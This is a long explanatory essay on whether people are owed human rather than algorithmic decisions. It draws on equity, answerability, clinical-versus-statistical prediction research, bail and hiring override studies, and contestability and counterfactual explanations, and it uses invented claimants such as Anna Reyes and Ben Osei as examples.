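Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws speak in general terms and that lawmakers cannot foresee every case. Where the general rule gives the wrong result, a fair judge decides as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle called this equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. In the *Rhetoric* he imagined a man who struck someone while wearing a ring. The man was guilty under the letter of a law against wounding with iron, but the lawmaker was not thinking of rings.

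A statistical score also treats people as members of a class. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) contrasts courts, which traditionally gained credibility by examining an individual closely, with predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from patterns in a population. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.

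Computer scientists have a similar-sounding standard, individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that this standard contradicts individual justice. Applying individual fairness requires comparing people. The software compared Reyes with 200,000 earlier claimants, so her score of 0.38 could satisfy individual fairness and still deny her individual justice.

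The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubted that anyone can judge without generalising. His *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) discusses the American rule that then made airline pilots retire at 60. The rule was crude, because many older pilots fly safely. But an airline that tested each pilot's heart and reflexes would be generalising too, since it could interpret the results only by knowing what happened to other people with similar ones. Similarly, an official who read the letter from Reyes's doctor would believe it because doctors usually tell the truth, and would expect her bad days to continue because joint diseases usually last.

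If Schauer is right, no human official can provide individual justice as Binns defines it, and the choice is only between cruder and finer generalisations. Aristotle's point still holds, because the law in his example failed because its author had not considered a particular fact. An official can notice such a fact even if no form has a question about it, which the software that scored Reyes had no way to do.

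Schauer's reply is also less convincing for punishment. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera criticises tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Sabera argues that punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals, even if the predictions become fairer or more accurate. The argument relies on negative retributivism, the theory that the state must never punish people more than they deserve. A judge who considers a fingerprint generalises to find out what the defendant did, whereas a risk score estimates what people like the defendant go on to do, and nobody deserves punishment for that. However, the objection applies equally to human predictions, since a judge who added two years to a sentence on a hunch that the defendant would reoffend would do the same wrong.

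### Mercy

Equity gives people what they deserve when the rule would not, whereas mercy gives them better than they deserve. Brennan-Marquez returned to this distinction in a lecture in February 2026. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), machines may help make legal outcomes more just, but mercy will be far harder to automate because legal rules cannot fully explain it. This is a more cautious claim than the earlier "impossible, even in principle".

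Much of what governments call clemency is really equity. The philosophical paper *Mercy* describes how President Obama reduced a drug offender's sentence in 2015 to the sixteen years she had already served. He did so because the punishment did not fit the crime, so he was giving her what he thought she deserved. He did the same for many other non-violent offenders. His Justice Department had published criteria for applicants, such as ten years served and no history of violence, and software could have sorted the applications by those criteria.

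Mercy in the strict sense is harder to automate but also harder to defend. *Mercy in Context* (Gray 2024) lists philosophers and lawyers on both sides. Jeffrie Murphy called mercy a vice that comes from dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel thought it undermined fair dealing, while Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff are among its advocates. In a benefits office the critics have the better case, because an undeserved favour to one claimant is unfair to the others. The Boston housing officials Lipsky described may well have thought themselves merciful when they bent the rules for elderly white tenants. Reyes believes the law entitles her to the benefit, so she is not asking for mercy.

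### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. People confided in ELIZA even though it understood nothing, and some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered "nothing".

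Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. In his view, people learn what matters in a human life by living one, with a body, a family and fears, and they cannot put everything they learn into words. A computer has had no such life, so he thought its intelligence must remain alien to human concerns. He granted that it might sometimes reach the correct decision, but only on a basis that no human should accept.

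In his review, "An Unreasonable Book," McCarthy replied that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum thought some work consists partly of respect and understanding between two people, so a machine with the same results would not be doing the same work. This is plausible for psychotherapy, but less so for deciding whether Reyes can pack boxes. An official knows what pain is like, but probably not what her disease is like, and would learn about it mainly from what she and her doctor had written.

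### Someone to answer for the decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) thinks the debate about AI judges has focused too much on whether their decisions would match the law. He thinks how a judge reaches a decision also matters, and names three considerations: explainability, answerability and reciprocity. A decision is answerable if someone can take responsibility for it, defend it to the person it harms and take the blame if it was wrong. A machine can print a justification, but blaming it achieves nothing. Pasquale mentions a related danger raised by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors, that companies could use "robots as liability shields" to deflect blame.

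The manager who set the threshold in Reyes's case could answer for it as a policy. But if Reyes asked why the agency had refused *her*, the manager could only repeat that she scored 0.38, because nobody ever formed a view on whether she can work. This is a reply to the obvious objection that institutions can answer for their machines. Pasquale cites a principle from the US Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* that the one who hears must be the one who decides. An official who signed the refusal without reading Reyes's file would also violate this principle.

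Some decisions require someone to have thought about the individual, but not all do. If a tax office makes the same arithmetical mistake in a million returns, it should correct the formula, and nobody needs to have considered each taxpayer. In a murder trial, however, someone should be prepared to say that the defendant is guilty and to defend that judgment.

Tasioulas applies the argument to machines that would replace appeal judges, not merely assist them, but he does not conclude that an AI could never properly replace a judge. Courts are more cautious in practice. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decision-making, at least for now.

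### When a machine can listen and give reasons

Suppose the agency gives Reyes's claim to a current language model instead of the scoring software. The model reads the doctor's letter and requests details of what happens on her bad days. It then writes two pages on whether her condition "substantially limits" her capacity to work, taking into account that few employers would keep a packer who cannot grip on three days of the week.

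Aristotle's point about unforeseen cases is then a much weaker reason to insist on a human decision, because the model can consider a fact that no form covers, and may do so more reliably than an official with forty files to finish. Weizenbaum's belief that computers cannot learn what judges know is also harder to defend, because language models learn from an enormous amount of what people have written about their lives. Reyes gets a hearing in one sense, since what she says can change the result.

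The arguments from role reversal and answerability are unaffected by how well a model performs, because they depend on what the decision-maker is. A model that converses perfectly still cannot need a disability benefit or take responsibility for refusing one. Whether Waldron's argument also holds depends on what recognising Reyes means. The model can recognise her if that means attending to what she says and responding to it, but if it means being aware of her, nobody knows how to establish that a model is.

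A person might reasonably mind learning, after a long and sympathetic interview, that the interviewer was software. Shany would require institutions to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and argues that this information would mean little unless people could also ask for a human.

Capable models also make it harder to say who decided. *The right to human decision* predicts that hybrids of human and AI will further blur the distinction between human and machine decisions. If an official reads a model's summary of Reyes's file and signs its draft, the decision is the official's only to the extent that the official has checked the model's work. A law that required only a human name on the letter would give Reyes someone to blame, but would not ensure that anyone had thought about her claim.

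### Punishment and everyday decisions

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson developed role reversal largely for criminal justice, and it is most convincing there. A conviction expresses a community's condemnation, and it is reasonable to think that only a member of the community can condemn someone on its behalf. A refused loan or benefit does not condemn anyone, though it can do as much damage as a short prison sentence.

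Shany would normally respect a person's clear preference for an automated decision, except in criminal cases and in life-and-death decisions in health care. He argues that the individual's consent is not enough in these cases because society has its own interest in keeping humans closely involved. Answerability explains the medical exception better than condemnation does, since a doctor who withdraws treatment condemns nobody. When a patient dies after such a decision, the family should be able to ask the person who made it to explain why.

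Answerability also gives Reyes a claim, though a more limited one. She could lose her home without the benefit, so an official should read her file, hear about her bad days and take responsibility for the decision before the refusal becomes final. Answerability does not require an official to handle her case from the start, and it would not require one for a parking fine.

None of these arguments establishes how many more mistakes people should accept in order to have a human decide, which is a central concern for critics of a right to a human decision, such as Huq. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would preserve some spheres of human judgement even if machines became better by every measure of results. In a benefits office, that would mean officials wrongly refusing some claimants whom a machine would have paid.

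## The view that accuracy and consistency matter more than who decides

A person wrongly denied a disability benefit loses the same money whether an official or a program made the mistake. People who start from this fact think an institution owes everyone the procedure least likely to get their case wrong. They also want consistency, because two people with the same illness should not get different answers just because different officials handled their files. They distrust discretion because it lets in mistakes, prejudice and luck.

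Whether human discretion really does this much harm depends on how well people and machines decide, which psychologists have studied for almost a century.

### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case in his or her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them according to what happened in earlier cases. Meehl was comparing ways of combining facts, so a formula could include an interviewer's impressions if somebody had recorded them. He limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and thought that open-ended questions required experts.

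In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five, according to the computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. When prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would fail, one was right 30% of the time and another 51%. Burgess's count was also right 51% of the time, and it produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists were undecided about many.

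Extra information did not necessarily help the experts. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from school grades, a range of tests, a long questionnaire and an interview. An equation that used only school grades and one aptitude score predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Meehl had about 20 such studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136. The formula was clearly better in 64, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two were nearly tied in the other 64. The expert had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the same survey by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average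 advantage at about 10%. The advantage is modest, but it appears in medicine, education, employment and criminal justice.

Recht thinks this result follows almost by definition from the way researchers score predictions. Suppose 100 claimants look identical in the data and 70 of them qualify. A program that grants all 100 claims gets 70 right. An official who suspects that some don't qualify, and refuses 30 without knowing which, can expect to get only 58 right (49 correct grants and 9 correct refusals). The official can beat the program only with information that separates the 70 from the 30. More generally, if a share *q* of people with the same data have some outcome, the most accurate single prediction is that all of them will have it when *q* is above one half, and that none will when *q* is below. Anyone who has only those data and is scored by an average does best to follow the statistics,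 provided the future resembles the past.

Meehl accepted that an expert may know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema this Friday because he goes on 90% of Fridays, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. Meehl argued that experts who claim to spot such exceptions should have their record checked like everyone else. In the studies he and Grove counted, the experts rarely predicted better than the formula even when they had additional information, so either such exceptions are rare or experts see them too often.

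Most of these studies concerned facts that somebody could later check, such as whether a man broke parole. But no later event will settle whether having three bad days a week "substantially limits" Anna Reyes's capacity to work, and her score only predicts what officials would have decided.

### Noise

Meehl's successors turned from accuracy to consistency. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is about unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases and unanimously chose prison in only three. In a fraud case where the average sentence was 8.5 years,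 one judge chose life in prison.

Bias, in the book's terms, is error that leans in one direction, while noise is scatter. The two add up in a standard statistical formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose Reyes should receive $100 a week, and three officials would award her $80, $100 and $120. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their squared errors average about 267. A program that always awards $85 has no noise and a squared error of 225. The program does better by the formula, although it underpays every claimant like her. With the officials, she had two chances in three of getting at least the full amount.

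Noise is unfair in its own right, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. But removing it doesn't always require a machine. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also recommend averaging several people's independent judgements, and having people assess the parts of a case separately before they form an overall view. If an agency could afford it, two officials could read each difficult claim.

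### Huq's argument

Aziz Huq applies this kind of evidence to the law. He considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision and argues that none of them supports such a right in general.

Huq argues that, on tasks both can do, the evidence generally shows machines making fewer mistakes than humans. This undercuts the simplest justification for a right to a human decision, which is that humans are more accurate. He adds that American courts treat accuracy as a property of a whole system, not a guarantee to each person. Even the criminal standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, tolerates some wrongful convictions. Huq takes seriously the danger that a machine's mistakes will fall more heavily on one race, but points out that returning decisions to more error-prone people can leave the same inequality in place.

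People might instead be owed the chance to take part in decisions about themselves. Huq doubts that taking part has much value when it cannot change the result, and a claimant may find an impersonal program less humiliating than a hurried official. Taking part matters more when the claimant knows something the institution doesn't. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

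Huq argues that if everyone had human review, as Taylor's case seems to support, reviewers would correct some of the machine's mistakes but also reverse some of its correct decisions. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. He also cites federal sentencing, where differences between judges almost doubled in some places after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. Some studies also found wider racial gaps after the change.

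Huq argues that limiting review to people who lost would not solve the problem either. Money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case, and a reviewer cannot easily tell an honest appeal from a dishonest one. A mistaken award can also take money from someone who needs it. If the program lacks a relevant fact, he would rather add it for everyone than let individuals point it out one at a time.

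The sentencing evidence is weaker than the probation evidence. It shows that judges disagreed more, which is noise, but nobody knows the correct sentence for each defendant. Huq himself says that disparities alone do not prove an arrangement flawed.

Another argument for a right to a human decision is that a state that relies on a machine may seem to act without reasons, or to treat people only as members of a group. Huq answers that governments often act without giving reasons, and that designers build reasons into a program when they choose its data and its target. Like Schauer, he thinks that predictions about people have to generalise. He makes a limited exception for blame. If courts convicted people because others like them often steal, nobody would have a reason to stop stealing, since the evidence against them would be the same whether or not they stole.

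The last justification is that human decisions benefit society by slowing the state down and perhaps limiting the power that large collections of data give to governments and companies. Huq shares some of these worries, but doubts that scattered individuals with a right to complain could do much about such power. He prefers audits and measures that break up concentrations of power directly.

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so about 38 in every 100 claims it scores at 0.38 turn out to qualify. Huq also requires that the program not rely on flawed training data, that it meet common industry standards of performance, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the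 details for later work. Reyes could use such a right to challenge the form that had no place to record her bad days, and if she won, every claimant like her would benefit.

Huq also accepts limits on machines. He would use them only where there are enough past cases and something suitable to predict, and not for decisions with an ethical or other normative element. He counts welfare among the areas where machines are feasible. But how much limitation is "substantial" is partly a question of values, so his own limit may rule out using a machine to decide Reyes's claim.

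### What happened to the people in jail

Huq's argument needs evidence that machines make fewer mistakes, which is hard to collect. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have worked. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because past decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or label. The missing outcomes would do little harm if judges detained people at random, but judges also react to things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. The people they detain may therefore be riskier than released people with identical records, and an algorithm that would free them may look safer than it is.

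Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around this problem using records of more than half a million bail cases in New York City. The courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges. They could then compare the algorithm's choices with those of the stricter judges without guessing what any jailed person would have done if released.

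In simulations of the whole city, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

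These gains are large, including a two-fifths reduction in the number of people jailed. But no judge had used the algorithm, and the simulation handed the whole decision to it. In a later study of New York judges, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates more cautiously that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

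### Judges and managers who override

A risk score in use gives more direct evidence about discretion, because judges can depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where bail judges saw two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation. The law there let judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so they were officially meant to assess the same risks the algorithm predicted.

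A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% it ranked safest. The judge had jailed some of those people, so the researchers estimated their behaviour by extrapolating from judges who released progressively larger shares of defendants in the same range of scores.

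They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, while the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to pick their overrides at random. These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. Under only the most optimistic or most pessimistic assumptions about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several methods of extrapolation gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible, but it still depends on extrapolation.

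The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm equally often and for defendants whose recorded facts were similar, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. When Angelova and colleagues built a program that imitated judges' decisions using only the recorded facts, the better judges beat it, while the weaker judges, whose impressions beyond those facts were mostly noise, did worse.

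Fear of blame can also lead people to override an algorithm. Albright (2024) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges could point to the algorithm if the defendant later committed a violent crime. Judges without such a recommendation may detain someone to protect their own reputations.

Employers' discretion has produced similar results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the grade. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than workers hired without it. This mattered because half of the firms' workers left within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

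The researchers then looked at 445 managers and counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. Managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Where firms measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive.

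Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after the green ones had declined. They tried to rule this out by looking at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, and that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The jobs were simple and solitary, and the authors warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled work.

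### Ten thousand claims

Averages like these can hide what happens to a small group. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 disability claims, and a panel of doctors and lawyers with unlimited time later determines who qualified. Most claimants have steady conditions, but 500 have conditions that come and go, like Reyes's. Officials get 12% of claims wrong in both groups. A program gets 6% of the steady cases wrong but half of the others, because the form has no question about bad days.

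| Claimants | Claims | Officials' errors | Program's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady condition | 9,500 | 1,140 | 570 |
| Condition that comes and goes | 500 | 60 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 820 |

The program makes 380 fewer mistakes, and an agency that looked only at the total would adopt it. But for someone whose illness comes and goes, the risk of a wrong decision rises from 12% to 50%.

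A check of overall calibration would not reveal the problem. Suppose 1,000 claims score 0.38 and 380 of those claimants qualify, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Steady conditions account for 900 of the claimants, and 300 of them qualify. The other 100 have conditions that come and go, and 80 of them qualify. The program refuses everyone who scores below 0.40, so it refuses all 80.

Consistency makes things worse for these claimants. If a second official independently reviewed the 60 claims that officials got wrong in this group, and erred no more often than usual, about seven mistakes would remain. Running the same program again would repeat all 250 of its mistakes.

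The agency could send the 500 unusual claims to officials and leave the rest to the program, which would reduce the total to 630 errors. It could do slightly better by instead adding a question about bad days. If the program then got only 6% of the unusual claims wrong, the total would fall to 600, with no human decisions. This supports Huq's preference for repairing the system over reviewing its decisions one by one.

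But somebody has to discover the problem before anyone can repair it. The agency could compare error rates between groups only if its data recorded who belonged to which group, and here the fault is that the question was never asked. The agency would have to learn about the bad days from a claimant who complained or an official who read a doctor's letter. A right to a well-calibrated decision therefore depends on people looking at individual cases, even if only to improve the program.

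### When discretion helps

In one well-documented case, officials did catch a program's mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score of 1 to 20 for most calls. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some scores, such as zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions.

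Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests the staff had picked out real need. At the top of the scale, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call, but staff investigated only 66% of these calls, and 57% of those wrongly scored that high.

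The staff had the caller's account and could open the same county records that the program used, which still showed the correct information. They had also screened calls for years before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, but they could not test them separately. Workers who start after the score is in use may never learn to read the records without it.

This does not contradict the findings about judges and managers. The hotline staff did better than a broken score, but nobody showed that they would have beaten a working one. Like the best 10% of bail judges, they had relevant information that the program lacked or had wrong. The hiring managers seem to have learned little from interviews about who would stay. Discretion helps when the person has such information and the time to use it, and when someone has checked that people in that position use it well.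 Seniority is a poor guide. The good and bad judges had similar years of experience, although the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

None of these studies tested a language model. Recht notes that such models can already process detailed health records, so the range of facts that only a human can take into account is shrinking.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges had been swayed by sympathy and hardly at all by precedent. Someone who values consistency will prefer the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model or the judges decided better, because the appeal had no outcome against which to check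 their decisions.

An agency that wants useful overrides could ask officials to name the fact the program missed, and could later check how those decisions turned out. In Reyes's case, that fact would be in the doctor's letter. Checking benefit decisions would take more work than checking bail decisions, where a missed hearing shows that a release was a mistake. A panel would have to re-examine a sample of claims, including refusals that nobody had appealed.

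## The view that people are owed reasons and a way to challenge

When a program wrongly refuses someone, they can report the mistake only if they know why they were refused and someone has to listen. Several lawyers and philosophers think institutions owe people reasons and a hearing even if the program doesn't improve as a result. They think it matters most that people can find out the reason for a decision and get mistakes corrected. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision about them and get it changed if it is wrong.

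The demand applies to both humans and machines. An official who turned down Anna Reyes without giving a reason would violate it, while an agency that used a program could meet it by giving her the reasons for the decision and a fair way to dispute them. But officials and programs have to be questioned differently. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that a lawyer can cross-examine an official but not a program. However, anyone with access to a program can run it again with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes.

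### Why people are owed reasons

In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or look after himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move into her apartment, and the manager of her building had a company called CoreLogic screen him. CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record without giving the charge, the date or the outcome. No court had ever convicted Mikhail. The manager, who had no information beyond the report, turned him down.

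The Red Cross refused a job to Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whose case Huq discusses, after a background-check company reported the drug charge of a Catherine Taylor in Illinois as hers. She at least knew what she had to disprove, but that did not get her records corrected. She found at least ten other companies with wrong reports about her, and one had a policy that it "will NOT modify records in any database upon notification of inaccuracies".

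The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, tell both stories and argue that the secrecy was a wrong separate from the lost job and apartment. They base this on autonomy, a person's capacity to run her life by her own values. In their view, a person has a claim to information about a decision system if the system has limited what she can do in an important part of her life and the information would help her correct or soften the effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge things she is responsible for, such as crimes. She also has a claim to correct false data about herself.

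Carmen Arroyo learned the reason for the decision too late to use it. Rubel and colleagues think she was still owed it, because people also need to understand what has happened to them and decide what to make of it. They compare withholding such information to a well-meant lie, which wrongs the person deceived even if the truth would not have changed what she did. Stronger considerations can override any of these claims, and the claims do not extend to trivial matters such as which songs an app recommends.

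The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in "The Right to Explanation" (2022), bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, roughly the ability of people to look after their own interests when dealing with institutions that have power over them. People who know how an institution decides can plan around its rules, for example by gaining the experience an employer rewards. If they also know why it decided against them, they can argue that it was wrong.

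Helping people plan is a weaker reason for explaining each decision individually than helping them speak up for themselves. Published criteria would often be enough for planning, and planning can't rid Reyes of a joint disease. But to speak up for herself, she needs to know which facts about her the agency used.

### What a challenge requires

Reyes first needs notice, which should tell her what the agency decided, on what facts and under which rule, and how long she has to respond. Her letter gave one sentence about the decision and thirty days to respond. She also needs grounds, a kind of reason that the agency must accept for changing its decision, such as a wrong fact or a misreading of "substantially limits". She may have the evidence herself, such as her doctor's letter, or the agency may have it, such as the entries that lowered her score. Someone who did not make the original decision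 must then reconsider it with an open mind and the power to reverse it. If Reyes wins, the remedy should include the months of benefit she missed and a corrected record, so that her next claim does not fail in the same way.

A challenge can fail at any of these points. Stewart argues that researchers and regulators have focused on telling people why they lost and neglected the rest. A person told that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation but can't check the number.

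Stewart classified 168 legal disputes over automated decisions in 19 countries. Among the disputes that had ended, claimants succeeded in 1 of the 11 where they never obtained evidence about the system, and in 56 of the 58 where they had partial access to evidence. This difference does not show that access to evidence caused claimants to succeed, because lawyers choose promising cases. Stewart also counted access as partial if claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims. In six disputes with online platforms, claimants had full evidence and still lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

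The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was undermining the hearings American law already guaranteed. Benefit systems in California and Texas cut people off without warning. Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could reconstruct a decision to dispute it. Citron also expected hearing officers to show automation bias. She thought courts would not disqualify them for it, because courts look for a personal interest in the case. She proposed that every system keep an audit trail of the facts and rules it applied, that agencies train hearing officers to expect computer errors, and that officers explain in detail any reliance on the computer. She opposed automating decisions that require discretion.

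Citron's most original argument is about cost. American courts decide whether to require an extra safeguard by weighing its cost to the government against what the person stands to lose and how many mistakes the safeguard would prevent. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to examine the code that refused Reyes a benefit worth $5,000 a year. A court considering only her case would not require the examination. But if the expert found a fault that affected 200 claimants, correcting it would restore $1 million a year, and the agency would pay for the examination only once. A right to a full hearing before every school suspension, by contrast, would cost money each time. The argument works best for a misprogrammed rule, which an agency can correct with a few lines of code, whereas a faulty statistical score may need new data and a new model.

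In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide regulation that most American proposals favour. Citron wrote about government, but they would consider the right for private companies too. One scheme they examine is the American procedure for disputing a credit card charge, under which the card company must investigate and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Reyes has no such protection and goes without the money while she waits.

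### A loan refused by six points

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to come out otherwise. Suppose an invented lender scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = 2 × income + 4 × years in current job − 3 × debt

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. Ben Osei, an invented applicant, earns $30,000 and has been in his job for two years. The lender's records show debts of $8,000. His score is 60 + 8 − 24 = 44, so the lender refuses him.

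Osei needs six more points and could get them through a change to any one of the three entries. Dollars and years can't be compared directly, so the lender finds the smallest change by dividing each one by how much that entry typically varies among its applicants.

| Entry | On record | Needed for approval | Typical spread | Relative size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $30,000 | $33,000 | $15,000 | 0.2 |
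| Years in job | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Debt | $8,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | 0.4 |

The lender therefore tells the applicant in writing that he would have received the loan if his income had been $33,000. If the lender had measured the changes to income and debt in plain dollars, it would have cited his debt instead.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind in 2017. A computer can find them by changing the inputs and running the program again, so the company doesn't have to reveal how the program works. Applicants can understand the explanations without knowing statistics.

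They are also easy to misuse as advice. If Osei moves to a new job that pays $33,000, his years in the job fall to zero and his score becomes 66 + 0 − 24 = 42, which is lower than before. The explanation was correct only if his income changed and nothing else did.

### Better luck next time

Suppose the lender's records are wrong. Osei has repaid a $4,000 loan that still appears on his file, so he owes only $4,000. His correct score is 60 + 8 − 12 = 56, and the lender should have approved his application. The letter about his income is true, but it leads him to try to earn more money when he should be disputing the file.

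In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) describe a similar mortgage applicant and distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse helps someone get a better decision in future, on the assumption that the past one was correct. Someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong and wants it undone. Osei would have spotted the mistake if the lender had told him that he needed debts of $6,000 or less, but nothing ensures that he receives that explanation rather than the one about income. Huang and Grote point out that the lender could find such errors more reliably by showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are right.

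Even when the records are correct, a small change that reverses the result does not prove a mistake, because every threshold has people just below it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the point precisely by separating three decisions about the same applicant:

- With perfect foresight, the lender would approve everyone who will repay.
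- With perfect statistics, it would approve when p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with the applicant's data x, and τ is the lowest chance the lender accepts.
- In practice, it approves when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the program's estimate of that chance and x̃ is the data on file.

Osei can overturn his refusal on the lender's own terms by showing that the estimate or the file was wrong and that the correct one would have led to approval. He would have an even better case if he could show that he will repay, but nobody can observe this in advance.

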